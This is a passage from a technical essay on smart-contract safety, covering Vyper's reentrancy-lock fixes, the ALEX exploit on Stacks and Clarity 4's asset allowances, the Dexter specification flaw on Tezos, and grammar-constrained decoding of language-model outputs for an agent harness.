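*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* compares the flawed pool code with a later version, which Curve compiled with Vyper 0.3.7 and deployed in April 2023. The source of both versions marks the deposit and withdrawal functions with the same key. For the later version, the paper proves from the bytecode that one lock keeps outside code from re-entering any of seven functions. The proof has to assume that no hash the pool computes equals 0, because the lock is stored in slot 0.

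Clarity's designers avoided this kind of fault by having no compiler.

### Vyper since the thefts

The team promised outside audits, rewards for reporting bugs, and a written specification of the language. It also said it would look for flaws in old compiler versions, because contracts compiled with them may still hold money.

Another flaw in the lock emerged within two months. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-42441* (2023) records that a lock whose key was an empty string produced no check in any version from 0.2.9 until 0.3.10 fixed it.

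The team also changed how it handles known bugs. Before version 0.3.0, the compiler ignored the lock on a contract's default function, which runs when a caller names no other. The bug was already in Vyper's public list of issues, but in April 2024 the team published it again as a security advisory so that automated tools would find it. According to CIRCL's *ghsa-m2v9-w374-5hj9* (2024), a search found no vulnerable contracts in use. Curve Finance's *State of Vyper & Curve Smart Contracts* describes a newer tool, Snakepit, which covers more than 30,000 contracts on over 20 blockchains and can identify those at risk when someone finds a compiler flaw.

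Version 0.4.0, released in June 2024, removed keys from the language. Each contract now has a single lock, which all its marked functions share, so the compiler doesn't have to match functions by key. Programmers can no longer let two groups of functions run independently.

Programmers can still forget to mark a function. Version 0.4.2, released in May 2025, lets them add one line to a contract to protect all its functions by default. ChainSecurity's *Vyper Compiler 0.4.2 Pull Requests*, an outside review, calls this a good security measure. According to Vyper's 2026 manual, protection still depends on the programmer adding that line, although Curve's article says it is now automatic.

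Vyper is still used, but on a smaller scale. In February 2026, Romanutti counted 7,959 Vyper contracts holding a total of more than $2.3 billion, down from over $30 billion at the peak. The core team depends heavily on grants and has set up the Foundation for Verified Software to find steadier funding.

Its main technical goal is a compiler mathematically proven to produce bytecode that always behaves as the source code specifies. Vyper's *Deep Verification* reports that precise mathematical descriptions of the Vyper language and Ethereum's bytecode already exist. Developers can use the Vyper description to prove properties of their source code, but the proof that the compiler preserves those properties is unfinished.

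## The ALEX theft on Stacks: a decidable language that called untrusted code

The fault that broke Curve's pools could not occur in Clarity, because Clarity has no compiler. Nodes on the Stacks blockchain store each contract's source code as written and run it directly. Every Clarity program also finishes, and no contract can call back into one that is still running. Even so, on June 6, 2025, an attacker stole between $8.3 million and $16.2 million from ALEX, an exchange on Stacks. ALEX let anyone list a token, and its contracts ran the token's code with the exchange's authority.

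### Halting, interpretation and the ban on reentrancy

Blockstack's original announcement, *Introducing Clarity the language for predictable smart contracts*, describes the language as "intentionally Turing incomplete". Programs cannot use recursion, and they can loop only over lists, whose maximum length the programmer must declare. Stacks' *Understanding Clarity's Decidability* explains that a program cannot loop through a map, which is a table with no maximum size. A crowdfunding contract could therefore record any number of backers in a map, but each backer would have to claim a refund separately. On Ethereum, a Ponzi-style game called GovernMental could not pay out because it first had to clear a table that had grown too large for the gas limit.

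The second choice was to interpret programs instead of compiling them. Stacks' *Clarity*, the official introduction, gives two reasons: a compiler can contain bugs, and people cannot easily read bytecode. But an interpreter can also contain bugs. Clarity 4 introduced a function that checks passkey signatures, but the function hashed its input one time too many. A contract that used it would have looked correct to anyone reading the contract's source. *Clarity 5 (and epoch 3.4)*, a proposal for the next version, corrected this and several other faults in the interpreter.

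The third choice, the ban on reentrancy, is harder to enforce because an exchange has to call tokens that did not exist when its programmers wrote it. Clarity handles this with traits. A trait is a list of functions with their argument and result types, such as a `transfer` function that takes an amount, a sender and a recipient. The exchange's code names only the trait, and whoever calls the exchange supplies a token contract that has those functions. A contract cannot store this choice, so the caller must supply the token each time. *A questionable design choice in Stacks/Clarity* (100proof, 2025) explains that this rule, together with a check that contracts do not call each other in a loop, makes reentrancy impossible.

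Clarity also aborts a transaction if ordinary arithmetic overflows. Left shifts are an exception, as in Move. Stacks' language reference, *Functions*, calls this a deliberate choice and tells programmers to multiply instead if they need overflow to be caught.

### What analysis can settle in advance

Because programs are bounded and calls cannot loop, a tool can answer some questions about a contract before anyone runs it:

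| Question | Can a tool answer it in advance? |
|---|---|
| Will this call finish? | Yes, always |
| What is the most it can cost? | Yes, once the tool knows every contract involved |
| Which contracts can it call? | Yes, apart from those that the caller will supply |
| Does a supplied token have a `transfer` function of the right type? | Yes |
| Will that function transfer the right tokens and do nothing else? | Not from the trait |
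| Does the exchange charge the right price? | Only if someone has written down what the right price is |

The cost analysis is useful in daily work. According to Stacks' *Latest Updates* (2026), the standard programming tools have shown each function's maximum cost above its definition since March 2026.

The official introduction goes further and says that with a decidable language, you can know with certainty from the code what the program will do. That does not hold for a function that calls a trait, because part of the program is missing until the caller supplies it. A person can read the missing part, since all source code on Stacks is public, but the exchange's contract had no direct way to do so in 2025. OpenIntents' *Protecting escrows* (2021) advised programmers to expect the worst from any token they call. For example, the token's `transfer` function might not transfer anything,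 or the token might report a different balance from one block to the next.

### Lending authority to a token

Clarity contracts commonly check permissions by reading `tx-sender`, which normally identifies the person who signed the transaction. It keeps the same value however many contracts the transaction passes through. If Alice calls an exchange and the exchange calls a token contract, `tx-sender` is still Alice, so the token contract lets the exchange's code move her tokens.

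When the exchange has to pay Alice, it sends its own tokens, so the token contract would refuse a request that appeared to come from her. The original version of the language had a function called `as-contract`, which ran the code inside it with `tx-sender` set to the exchange.

But `as-contract` applied to everything that ran during the call, including the token's own code. Suppose the exchange holds bitcoin tokens and calls `transfer` on a token that an attacker wrote. The attacker's function can then call the bitcoin token's contract to send the exchange's balance to the attacker. The bitcoin token's contract identifies the exchange as the sender and makes the transfer, which makes the exchange a confused deputy. The ban on reentrancy does not prevent this, because the attacker's code does not have to call the exchange back.

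OpenIntents described this danger in November 2021, more than three years before the theft. It had found the pattern in Catamaran Swaps, another exchange on Stacks, and said the exchange had disabled the affected features. ALEX had also received a relevant warning in an early audit, Least Authority's *ALEX Protocol Smart Contracts* (2022), which included a suggestion headed "Guard Against Trap Tokens".

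As another safeguard, Stacks lets users attach post-conditions to a transaction, such as a requirement that exactly 500 STX (the blockchain's own currency) leave a given account. If the result differs, the nodes undo the whole transaction. This protects users but not exchanges, because the sender chooses the conditions, and in a theft the sender is the attacker. According to a 2024 discussion cited by 100proof, an attacker could attach a condition allowing the victim contract to send any amount.

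Post-conditions also ignore anything that is not a transfer. In October 2024, 100proof and a colleague, neumo, found that a seller of an NFT (a token that represents a unique item) could attach a malicious contract to the sale. When someone bought the item, that contract would use the buyer's authority to put the buyer's other NFTs on sale for a millionth of an STX each. Listing those NFTs would not transfer them, so the post-conditions would pass, and the attacker could then buy them. The two researchers reported this to many of the affected projects, and nearly all declined to fix it.

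### A failed deployment as proof

ALEX tried to keep malicious tokens out. Its *Analysis of June 6 Security Incident* (2025) describes a function, `create2`, that let anyone open a trading pool for a new token if the token's code matched an approved template. The user had to supply the transaction that deployed the token. ALEX's contract compared the code in that transaction with the template, then checked that the transaction was in a Stacks block.

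Nodes discard all the changes that a failed transaction makes, but on Stacks they can still record the transaction itself in a block. The attacker used such a record:

1. The attacker submitted a harmless contract that matched the template but depended on another token that did not exist yet. The deployment failed, and block 1,508,036 recorded the attempt.
2. In the same block, the attacker deployed a malicious contract under the same name, which was still free.
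3. In the next block, the attacker deployed the missing token.
4. The attacker called `create2` and supplied the failed deployment as proof. The code in it matched the template and the transaction was in a block, so ALEX approved the contract that now had that name.
5. In block 1,508,068, 32 blocks after the first step, the attacker began withdrawing money from ALEX's pools.

According to Halborn, after the approval the attacker's token received permissions on the vault that held the exchange's assets, and the attacker changed a setting that activated the token's malicious `transfer` function. When someone requested a swap, ALEX called that function through `as-contract`, and the function drained the vault.

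Each transaction finished, and Clarity prevented reentrancy throughout. The malicious code was also on the blockchain in readable form before the first withdrawal.

### Three explanations of the cause

ALEX blamed "a current on-chain limitation", namely that Clarity contracts could not reliably tell a failed transaction from a successful one. It said nobody had documented this limitation or anticipated it in standard audits.

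Stacks Foundation's *Statement Regarding ALEX Incident on June 6th, 2025* (2025) rejected this explanation. ALEX had relied on a library function, `was-tx-mined-compact`, which reports whether a transaction is in a block but not whether it succeeded. The Foundation called the theft an application fault and said that other exchanges on Stacks did not have this fault. It also said that applications in Clarity, as in many other contract languages, are known to need their own checks on the contracts they use.

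Halborn disagreed with ALEX for a different reason. It considered the vault's access control the root cause, since a token should never have received the exchange's authority.

These explanations describe two separate faults, and the attacker needed both. The faulty check let the malicious token in, and `as-contract` then gave it access to assets outside its own pool. ALEX's account explains the first fault in detail, but not why a listed token could withdraw other tokens. Halborn's explanation matters more for the size of the loss, because a narrower permission would have limited the danger to people who traded that token. The Foundation is right that ALEX's check treated the library's result as proof of more than it showed. ALEX also has a point, because contracts could not yet read each other's code and it had to rely on indirect evidence. Clarity's developers added a direct way to check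 five months later.

The sources also disagree about what the audits covered. ALEX says that CoinFabrik reviewed the listing feature, its transaction checks and the core contracts in February 2025. Halborn says that recent audits covered new features but not the older code that the attacker exploited.

The loss figures differ mainly because they count different tokens. ALEX put the loss at $8.3 million, of which about $5.7 million was in STX, according to ForkLog. On the day of the theft, Protos' *Bitcoin DeFi project ALEX exploited again, aBTC depegs* cited an estimate of $14 million by the security firm QuillAudits. Halborn's figure was $16.18 million because it included ALEX's own token and aBTC, a token that represents bitcoin, neither of which was on ALEX's list. ALEX promised to repay users in full, based on its own list.

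### Code hashes and asset allowances in Clarity 4

Stacks announced Clarity 4 on November 11, 2025, in *Clarity 4 is Now LIVE*. Two of the additions in Clarity 4 address the two faults at ALEX.

The first, `contract-hash?`, returns a hash of another contract's source code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. An exchange can compare it with the hash of an approved template. The function looks up the contract that currently has the given name, so an attacker can no longer use the record of a failed deployment. It also takes little computation, because nodes already store the hash. In Stacks Foundation's *SIP-033 Update* (2025), Dylan Floyd of Bitflow says the exchange plans to use the function to mark trading pools as verified. Anyone could still open an unverified pool, but users would know the risk.

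A matching hash proves only that two texts are identical. If the template has a bug, so does every verified copy. The hash also doesn't cover other contracts that the code calls. ALEX's template relied on an underlying token, which the attacker had also written.

The second addition limits what can leave an account during a call. Clarity 4 replaced `as-contract` with `as-contract?`, which by default lets none of the contract's assets leave. The programmer lists exceptions, called allowances, each for a particular asset and usually with a maximum amount. A related function, `restrict-assets?`, does the same for any account the programmer names. When the enclosed code finishes, the interpreter compares what left the account with the allowances. If too much left, it undoes everything the enclosed code did and returns an error.

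Suppose an exchange holds 1,000 GEM (an invented token), 200,000 STX and 30 bitcoin tokens. A trader buys 50 GEM, and the exchange calls GEM's `transfer` function inside `as-contract?` with a single allowance, for 50 GEM:

| What GEM's code does during the call | Result |
|---|---|
| Sends the trader 50 GEM | The transfer stands |
| Sends 100 GEM | Undone, with error 0 |
| Sends 50 GEM to the trader and 200,000 STX to its author | Undone, with error 128 |
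| Sends 20 GEM | The transfer stands, although the trader is 30 short |

The error number is the position in the list of the allowance that the code exceeded, counting from 0. A list can contain at most 128 allowances, numbered 0 to 127, so 128 can indicate that an asset without an allowance left the account. Under the old `as-contract`, all four transfers would have stood. GEM's code also cannot get round the limit by sending tokens out, taking them back and sending them again. *restrict-assets?*, by obycode, specifies that the interpreter adds up everything that leaves and does not subtract what returns.

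The last row shows that an allowance sets a maximum but no minimum. The trader can set a minimum with a post-condition requiring the exchange to send at least 50 GEM.

An allowance also cannot prevent harm that involves no transfer. GEM's code still runs with the exchange's authority, so it could change a setting in another contract that trusts the exchange, then take the money in a later transaction. OpenIntents warned in 2021 that a token might prepare a theft this way.

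Programmers can also opt out of the protection. An allowance called `with-all-assets-unsafe` permits everything, and the reference warns against using it except with code the programmer has verified by other means. Programmers can also still deploy a new contract in an earlier version of Clarity, which has the old `as-contract`.

### Later versions

Clarity 5, scheduled for April 2, 2026, mostly fixed problems in the interpreter. It also raised the maximum call depth within a transaction from 64 to 128 because several applications had been reaching the limit.

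Two related changes arrived with it, one of which improved post-conditions. Large financial applications move assets among many contracts in ways a user cannot predict, and *Improved Post-Conditions* explains that users habitually approved transactions with no general limit on transfers. In the new "originator" mode, users limit only what leaves their own accounts. Contracts that hold money are expected to protect it themselves with `as-contract?`.

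The other change removed `at-block`, a function for reading the blockchain's past state. Stacks Foundation's *Voting is Open for SIP-039 (Clarity 5)* (2026) estimated that this would let nodes store a few gigabytes instead of about a terabyte. Contracts already on the blockchain that called `at-block` now fail when they reach that call. Their source code hasn't changed, but because Clarity is interpreted, what they do also depends on the current interpreter. Curve's old contracts, by contrast, kept both their bytecode and the bug in it.

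The current version, Clarity 6, became active in the summer of 2026. It adds an allowance that lets a call change a staking position (STX locked up to earn rewards) without locking more. It also has built-in functions for checking Bitcoin transactions, which contracts previously did with a library.

### Unbounded computation from bounded programs

Clarity guarantees that each call finishes, but a contract keeps its data between calls, and people can call it any number of times. *Self-Reproducing Coins as Universal Turing Machine* (Chepurnoy, Kharin and Meshkov, 2018) proves that a blockchain can be Turing-complete even if its contract language has no loops or recursion.

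They worked with Ergo, a blockchain that, like Bitcoin, attaches a script to each coin to control how people can spend it. A coin can also carry data. A transaction destroys the coins it spends and creates new ones.

The proof uses Rule 110, a simple system that other researchers had already shown to be Turing-complete. It consists of a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and one rule for producing the next row. A cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1.

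In the simplest version, one coin carries the whole row, and its script makes two checks. The data in the new coin must be the correct next row, and the new coin must have the same script. The second check makes the coin reproduce itself, so the next transaction has to follow the same rule. With five cells, and the two ends of the row joined, the first three transactions give:

| Transaction | Row in the new coin |
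|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 0 1 |
| First | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| Second | 0 0 1 1 1 |
| Third | 0 1 1 0 1 |

Each script does a fixed amount of work and stops. The loop consists of people submitting one transaction after another.

This version falls short because a Turing-complete system also needs unlimited memory, and a blockchain must limit the size of a coin. Chepurnoy and colleagues therefore gave each coin a single cell. A transaction normally calculates a new cell by spending three coins, which hold the old cell and its two neighbours. It then creates three identical copies of the result, because three cells in the next row will depend on it. The row can grow without limit while each transaction stays small.

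Running a useful program this way would be impractical because someone has to create and submit every step of the calculation. The result shows what is possible in principle, and Chepurnoy and colleagues suggest that it may extend to other contract languages, such as that of Waves, a blockchain whose developers had described its contracts as not Turing-complete.

They do not discuss Clarity, but the same reasoning seems to apply. A Clarity contract could keep one cell in each entry of a map, which has no maximum size, and update one cell per call. A tool could still compute in advance the resources each call would use. But no tool could decide, for every such contract, whether some series of calls would produce a particular result, such as releasing the contract's money. The ALEX theft also took several transactions, and the first was a harmless deployment that failed.

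For some contracts, developers can still prove properties that hold for any number of calls. For example, if a contract starts with enough money to cover what it owes, and no single call can change that, then no series of calls can either. Bounded programs make such proofs easier because a tool has a limited number of paths to check in each call. But a proof covers only the property that someone chose to check, as the developers of Dexter, an exchange on Tezos, found out.

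## The Dexter flaw on Tezos: a program proved to meet a mistaken specification

Dexter was an exchange on the Tezos blockchain where people traded tez, the blockchain's own currency, for other tokens. The software company camlCase released it on September 30, 2020. Engineers at Nomadic Labs, a company that develops Tezos, had proved mathematically that the program did what its specification required. In February 2021, Nomadic Labs discovered that anyone could take about half of the tez in a Dexter pool without paying. The program still matched its specification, because the specification allowed this too.

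### Michelson's typed stack

Tezos contracts run in Michelson, a small low-level language that its designers intended for formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about programs. A Michelson program works on a stack, a pile of values. Each instruction takes its inputs from the top of the pile and puts its result back there. Tezos' *Michelson*, the language's reference manual, includes a four-instruction program that computes (x + 5) × 10. If x is 3, it runs like this:

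| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| (start) | 3 |
| `PUSH nat 5` | 5, 3 |
| `ADD` | 8 |
| `PUSH nat 10` | 10, 8 |
| `MUL` | 80 |

Every instruction has a type that describes the stack before and after it. `ADD`, for example, needs two numbers and leaves one. Nodes check a program against these types before they accept it, so no instruction in an accepted program runs on a stack of the wrong size or contents.

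*Mi-Cho-Coq, a framework for certifying Tezos Smart Contracts* (Bernardo, Cauderlier and colleagues, 2019) describes other choices in Michelson that make proofs easier. Integers have no maximum size, so sums cannot overflow. Division gives an empty result if the divisor is 0, and the programmer must decide what happens then. As in Scilla, a contract must finish its own work before it calls another. The contract returns its new storage and a list of operations, such as payments and calls, for the nodes to carry out. Unlike Clarity, Michelson is Turing-complete, so Tezos still needs gas.

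### From a specification to a proof

Coq is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Its developers finished renaming it the Rocq Prover in March 2025 (Rocq, 2025). Mi-Cho-Coq models Michelson in Coq so that people can state and prove theorems about Michelson contracts.

Bernardo and colleagues' small example is a contract that takes votes for the best verification tool, at 5 tez a vote. Its specification has a precondition, which must hold for a call to succeed, and a postcondition, which describes the result:

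- **Precondition:** the caller pays at least 5 tez and chooses a tool on the ballot.
- **Postcondition:** the chosen tool has one more vote, the other counts and the ballot stay the same, and the contract emits no operations.

To prove that a program meets a specification, Mi-Cho-Coq works backwards from the postcondition. Suppose the arithmetic program above must return at least 100. Then the number must be at least 10 before the multiplication by 10, and x must be at least 5 before the addition. Mi-Cho-Coq calculates this starting condition automatically, and a person then proves that the specification's precondition implies it.

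Bernardo and colleagues proved the voting contract correct. But nobody can ever withdraw the payments, because a contract sends money by emitting an operation and this one never emits any. That is harmless in a teaching example. If the designers had wanted to collect the money, the contract would have been useless to them, even though the proof would have been just as valid.

### What the Dexter proof covered

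Dexter's specification gave the new storage and the emitted operations for each of the contract's 11 entrypoints, the functions that outsiders can call. Nomadic Labs and camlCase wrote it in ordinary language, and Nomadic Labs then translated it into Coq and proved that the Michelson code satisfied it. Separate teams specified, programmed and verified the contract so that nobody could quietly change the code or the specification to make them match. For three entrypoints, however, the person who wrote the specification also helped with the proof because time was short. The specification took Nomadic Labs two person-weeks and the proof took four. With the imported contract, the specification and proof came to 2,983 lines of Coq.

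The work exposed errors, which the developers fixed before the release. The code lacked some input checks, for example, and some entrypoints accepted orders that arrived exactly at their deadline, which they should have rejected. One entrypoint emitted a payment and a token transfer in the wrong sequence, which could have caused problems for another contract that traded with Dexter.

Nomadic Labs also published a list of what it had not proved:

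- It could not guarantee that the specification was sound, meaning that it agreed with common-sense economic rules, such as that nobody can remove a depositor's money without permission. The company called this "garbage in, garbage out".
- It had not verified what happened after Dexter called other contracts, because Mi-Cho-Coq could model only one contract call at a time.
- It had not verified properties over time, such as that a person who deposits money can always withdraw it later.

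### The owner of the tokens

The flaw was in `tokenToXtz`, the entrypoint for selling tokens to Dexter. Nomadic Labs' *A technical description of the Dexter flaw* (2021) lists the five things a caller had to supply: the number of tokens, the least tez the caller would accept, a deadline, the address to pay, and the owner of the tokens.

Dexter calculated the price and emitted two operations. One paid the tez, and the other called the token's contract to move the tokens from the owner to Dexter. If either failed, the whole transaction failed. The token's contract allowed a transfer only if the caller owned the tokens or had the owner's permission to spend them, called an allowance, so sellers gave Dexter an allowance before they traded.

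But the caller did not have to be the owner. If Alice had left an allowance open, Bob could name her as the owner and himself as the person to pay. Dexter would then sell Alice's tokens and send Bob the proceeds, which made it a confused deputy. Nomadic Labs found that several depositors had small allowances left over.

The caller could also name Dexter itself as the owner. Dexter would then call the token's contract to move its own tokens, which is always allowed, and the contract would move them from Dexter to Dexter. Dexter would pay the caller for tokens it already had. Michelson's types could not prevent this, because the type `address` accepts any well-formed Tezos address.

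The price formula limited the damage. Leaving fees aside, Dexter kept the number of tez multiplied by the number of tokens constant. A pool of 1,000 tez and 1,000 tokens has a product of 1,000,000. If someone sells it 1,000 tokens, it has 2,000 tokens and must keep 500 tez, so it pays out 500. Milo, Nielsen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework*, give the full formula, which includes a 0.3% fee:

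payout = tokens sold × 997 × tez in pool ÷ (tokens in pool × 1,000 + tokens sold × 997)

This comes to 499.25 tez. Dexter kept its own count of its tokens, and that count would have been wrong after the false sale:

| | Tez in the pool | Tokens Dexter has recorded | Tokens Dexter holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After an honest sale of 1,000 tokens | 500.75 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
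| After a sale that names Dexter as the owner | 500.75 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

A single false sale could take at most about half of the tez, because Dexter could not send itself more tokens than it had.

The caller was the only safe owner to name, so the field served no purpose. Nomadic Labs blamed the specification, but the second limit on its list was just as relevant. The company had illustrated that limit with this entrypoint, saying that it would like to prove that Dexter receives the tokens after a sale, but that Mi-Cho-Coq could not express this property. The property is false when Dexter is the owner, so trying to prove it would probably have exposed the flaw.

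### The audit and the tests

The proof was one of three checks on Dexter. The security firm Trail of Bits had also audited it for four weeks, and its report, *Dexter* (2020), lists 14 findings, five of high severity. One was that an attacker could drain Dexter's assets by abusing the entrypoint that updated its token count. According to Nomadic Labs, the audit found attacks that relied on calls between contracts, which Mi-Cho-Coq could not have detected. None of the 14 headings mentions the owner field.

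camlCase had also used property-based testing. In this method, a programmer states a property that should always hold, and a tool tries to break it with thousands of random inputs. Milo and colleagues later demonstrated the method on a different flaw, which the developers had fixed before Dexter's release. The property was that nobody should earn more by splitting a sale into parts. Their tool found that a user could sell 14 tokens for 5 tez and then 16 tokens for another 5, although a single sale of 30 tokens would have paid only 9. The second sale began before the payment for the first had left the contract, so Dexter used an outdated number of tez to set the price. A proof about one call at a time could not reveal this.

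Whether a test finds a flaw can depend heavily on the property it checks. Milo and colleagues also tested iToken, a token on Ethereum from which an attacker stole $8 million in September 2020 after two audits had missed the fault. Its transfer function read the sender's and the recipient's balances before changing either. If a user with 100 tokens sent 40 to themselves, the function first wrote 60 and then replaced it with 140. As with Dexter, the programmers had not considered that two parties to a transfer might be the same. A test for transfers to oneself would have found the flaw, but only someone who already suspected it would have written that test. Milo and colleagues instead tested whether transfers left the total of all balances unchanged, and the tool found the flaw without any hint about transfers to oneself.

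### The rescue

Nomadic Labs found the owner flaw by accident while preparing an upgrade that would change the order in which Tezos carries out calls between contracts. It was reviewing contracts that the change might affect. Its *Dexter Flaw Discovered; Funds are Safe* (February 20, 2021) explains that the company told camlCase and kept the flaw secret until publicity could no longer harm Dexter's users. Meanwhile, rescuers used the flaw to empty the contract and then returned the money to its owners. The company also quoted its earlier warning about unsound specifications and called it "prophetic."

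Nomadic Labs (2021) reports that Dexter came back online with a patch while the company and the developers of LIGO, a language that compiles to Michelson, rewrote the program. The company soon proved that the new code matched its new specification, but noted that this only restored the confidence people once had in the old version.

### Proving that the description is safe

The successor, Dexter 2, became the basis of an exchange contract that Tezos itself relies on. In a feature called liquidity baking, the blockchain creates 2.5 tez in every block and pays them into the contract to encourage people to deposit money there. The developers expected the contract to hold a very large balance.

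Nomadic Labs' *Progress report on the verification of Liquidity Baking smart contracts* (2021) describes a proof that the code matches its specification, as well as proofs that the contract has properties its users want. One such property is that the contract never gets stuck by dividing by zero. This depends on a tiny first deposit that belongs to an address nobody controls, so nobody can empty the pool.

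Another property protects depositors, who receive liquidity tokens that represent their shares of the pool. Nomadic Labs proved that no call can reduce this ratio:

tez × tokens ÷ (liquidity tokens)²

Suppose the pool in the table above has issued 1,000 liquidity tokens. The ratio starts at 1, and the fee raises it to about 1.0015 after the honest sale. The ratio would fall if an attacker could remove tez without adding tokens.

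However, the theorem uses the amounts the contract has recorded, not the amounts it holds. The false sale leaves the same records as the honest one, so the recorded ratio would also rise to 1.0015, even though the tokens in the pool give a ratio of only 0.5. To rule out the old flaw, someone also has to show that the contract holds at least as many tokens as it has recorded.

Nomadic Labs could only test this, because it involves two contracts. The company generated random sequences of calls and compared the contracts' records after each block. It also looked for what it called a global gain, in which an attacker gets richer in one asset without giving up any other, as in the false sale. It ran 100 calls from each of 100 starting points and found no such gain. These tests used a simpler contract in place of the bitcoin token that the exchange trades. Nomadic Labs' *Follow-up on the verification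 of Liquidity Baking smart contracts* (2021) reports that the company later tested some of the proved properties too, partly to catch mistakes in future versions.

The second team came from Runtime Verification, the firm that had verified Ethereum's deposit contract. Its *Dexter 2's Formal Verification* (2021) describes a machine-checked proof that the compiled Michelson code behaves as expected at every entrypoint. The team also proved by hand that the value of a depositor's share never falls. It listed requirements for the tokens that Dexter 2 trades, since a badly behaved or upgradeable token contract could still cause losses.

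Machine-checked proofs across several contracts came a year later. A trade between two kinds of token on Dexter 2 involves six contracts. In *Formalising Decentralised Exchanges in Coq*, Nielsen, Annenkov and Spitters (2022) first proved a general theorem that the calls one contract has sent to another are exactly the calls the other has received from it. This let them prove facts about each contract separately and then combine them. They worked with their own version of Dexter 2, written in Coq, and generated Tezos code from it.

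| Property of Dexter 2 or the contract based on it | Machine-checked proof | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Each call does what its description requires | Nomadic Labs; Runtime Verification; Nielsen and colleagues | |
| The value behind each share never falls | Nomadic Labs, for recorded amounts | Runtime Verification, on paper |
| The recorded tez match the tez held | Nielsen and colleagues | Nomadic Labs, by testing |
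| The recorded liquidity tokens match those issued | Nielsen and colleagues | Nomadic Labs, by testing |
| The contract holds at least the traded tokens it has recorded | | Nomadic Labs, by testing |

While formalising Dexter 2, Nielsen and colleagues found mistakes in its ordinary-language specification. A program that followed that specification exactly would have had vulnerabilities similar to the original Dexter's. The real code did not follow it on those points, which kept the money safe. The developers confirmed that the specification was wrong.

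### Mistaken specifications elsewhere

Cryptographic software has had the same problem, even though its specifications are mostly published mathematical standards. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, recalls that over nine years the developers of HACL*, a verified library used in Firefox and Linux, twice found bugs in the specifications behind their proofs. Most of its other bugs were in unverified code. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, found 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux, a newer library that Bhargavan helps develop, and in a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and four, including a wrong constant, were in the specifications and proofs.

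No published standard defines which trades on an exchange are fair. *Correct and Computable Specifications in Lean* (Sorensen, 2026) lists thefts from contracts that behaved as written but were poorly specified. In 2022, for example, an attacker used a flash loan to get enough votes to control Beanstalk, a project on Ethereum, and about $77 million was lost. Sorensen, who works at the Ethereum Foundation, calls specifying such systems largely an open problem. AI can now write many of the proofs, which leaves people more time for specifications, but Sorensen warns that AI will write bad specifications too.

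## Constrained decoding: restricting what a model can write

Blockchain nodes check a contract after someone has written it, and an agent's harness can check commands in the same way. Constrained decoding restricts what a model can write as it writes. Developers widely use it to get well-formed data and function calls from language models. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's API as one commercial service that uses it.

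### Masking one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software uses these probabilities to choose one. Constrained decoding adds three operations before the choice:

1. A parser reads the text so far and marks the tokens that can come next. A token passes if at least one valid output begins with the existing text plus that token.
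2. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero. Programmers call this masking.
3. The software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

If p is the model's probability for a token t and q is the probability after masking, then:

q(t) = p(t) ÷ (sum of p over all permitted tokens), if t is permitted

q(t) = 0, if it is not

Constrained decoding works with any model that writes from left to right, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that OpenAI's service did not provide them at the time, so outside developers could not use the method on its models.

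The payments assistant from the first section could use this grammar, in which a vertical bar means "or":

```
command  → PAY payee amount | BALANCE | ASK question
payee    → ACME | BIRCH
amount   → a whole number from 1 to 500
question → any text
```

Suppose the assistant reads an invoice that looks like a duplicate. Without a grammar, the model would most likely begin with "This", as in "This invoice looks like a duplicate". If each word is one token, masking might have the following effect:

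| First token | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| This | 0.90 | No | 0 |
| PAY | 0.06 | Yes | 0.60 |
| ASK | 0.03 | Yes | 0.30 |
| BALANCE | 0.01 | Yes | 0.10 |

The parser also has to look ahead. After `PAY ACME 5`, the model can add any digit, because 50 to 59 are all within the limit. After `PAY ACME 51`, it cannot add another digit, because the result would be at least 510, which is over the limit.

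Tokens often do not line up with the words of a grammar, which makes parsing harder. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language with the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. A model may write "b" and "v" as separate tokens, so the software has to keep track of all three operators as possibilities. Checking the whole vocabulary this way could be slow, but *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a method that works out in advance what each token requires of the parser's state. It can then find all the valid tokens in one pass, and runs at close to the speed of unconstrained generation. The preparation depends on both the grammar and the vocabulary, so it is worthwhile only for a grammar that a developer uses often.

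### What the guarantee covers

If the parser works correctly, every finished output is a valid sentence of the grammar, but an unfinished output may not be. Masking blocks a token only if no valid output of any length could follow it. In JSON, a common data format that nests items inside brackets, a model can therefore keep opening brackets until it reaches its length limit. Dang and colleagues tested function calls in JSON with a limit of 128 tokens, and ordinary masking produced a valid call only about 95% of the time. Their method also blocks any token after which no valid ending would fit within the limit, which raised the figure to 100%. It made generation 10% slower than with no constraint, compared with 8% for ordinary masking. Without such a method, the harness has to discard unfinished commands, much as nodes undo a transaction that runs out of gas.

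The software that does the parsing and masking, called a grammar engine, is part of the agent's trusted base. Many agents may depend on the same engine. According to Özgü and colleagues, two widely used programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, both include the engine XGrammar. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that existing engines often crash or produce incorrect output. It introduces an engine of only 800 lines of Python and argues that a small engine is easier to test.

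A valid command can still be wrong, and masking can make a wrong command more likely. In the duplicate invoice example, masking turned a payment from a 6% possibility into the most likely outcome. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the model would most likely have written "great" or "huge", but the grammar allowed neither. The software chose "real" from the unlikely words that remained, and the output became "real disaster" when the correct answer was "major success".

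### How masking distorts probabilities

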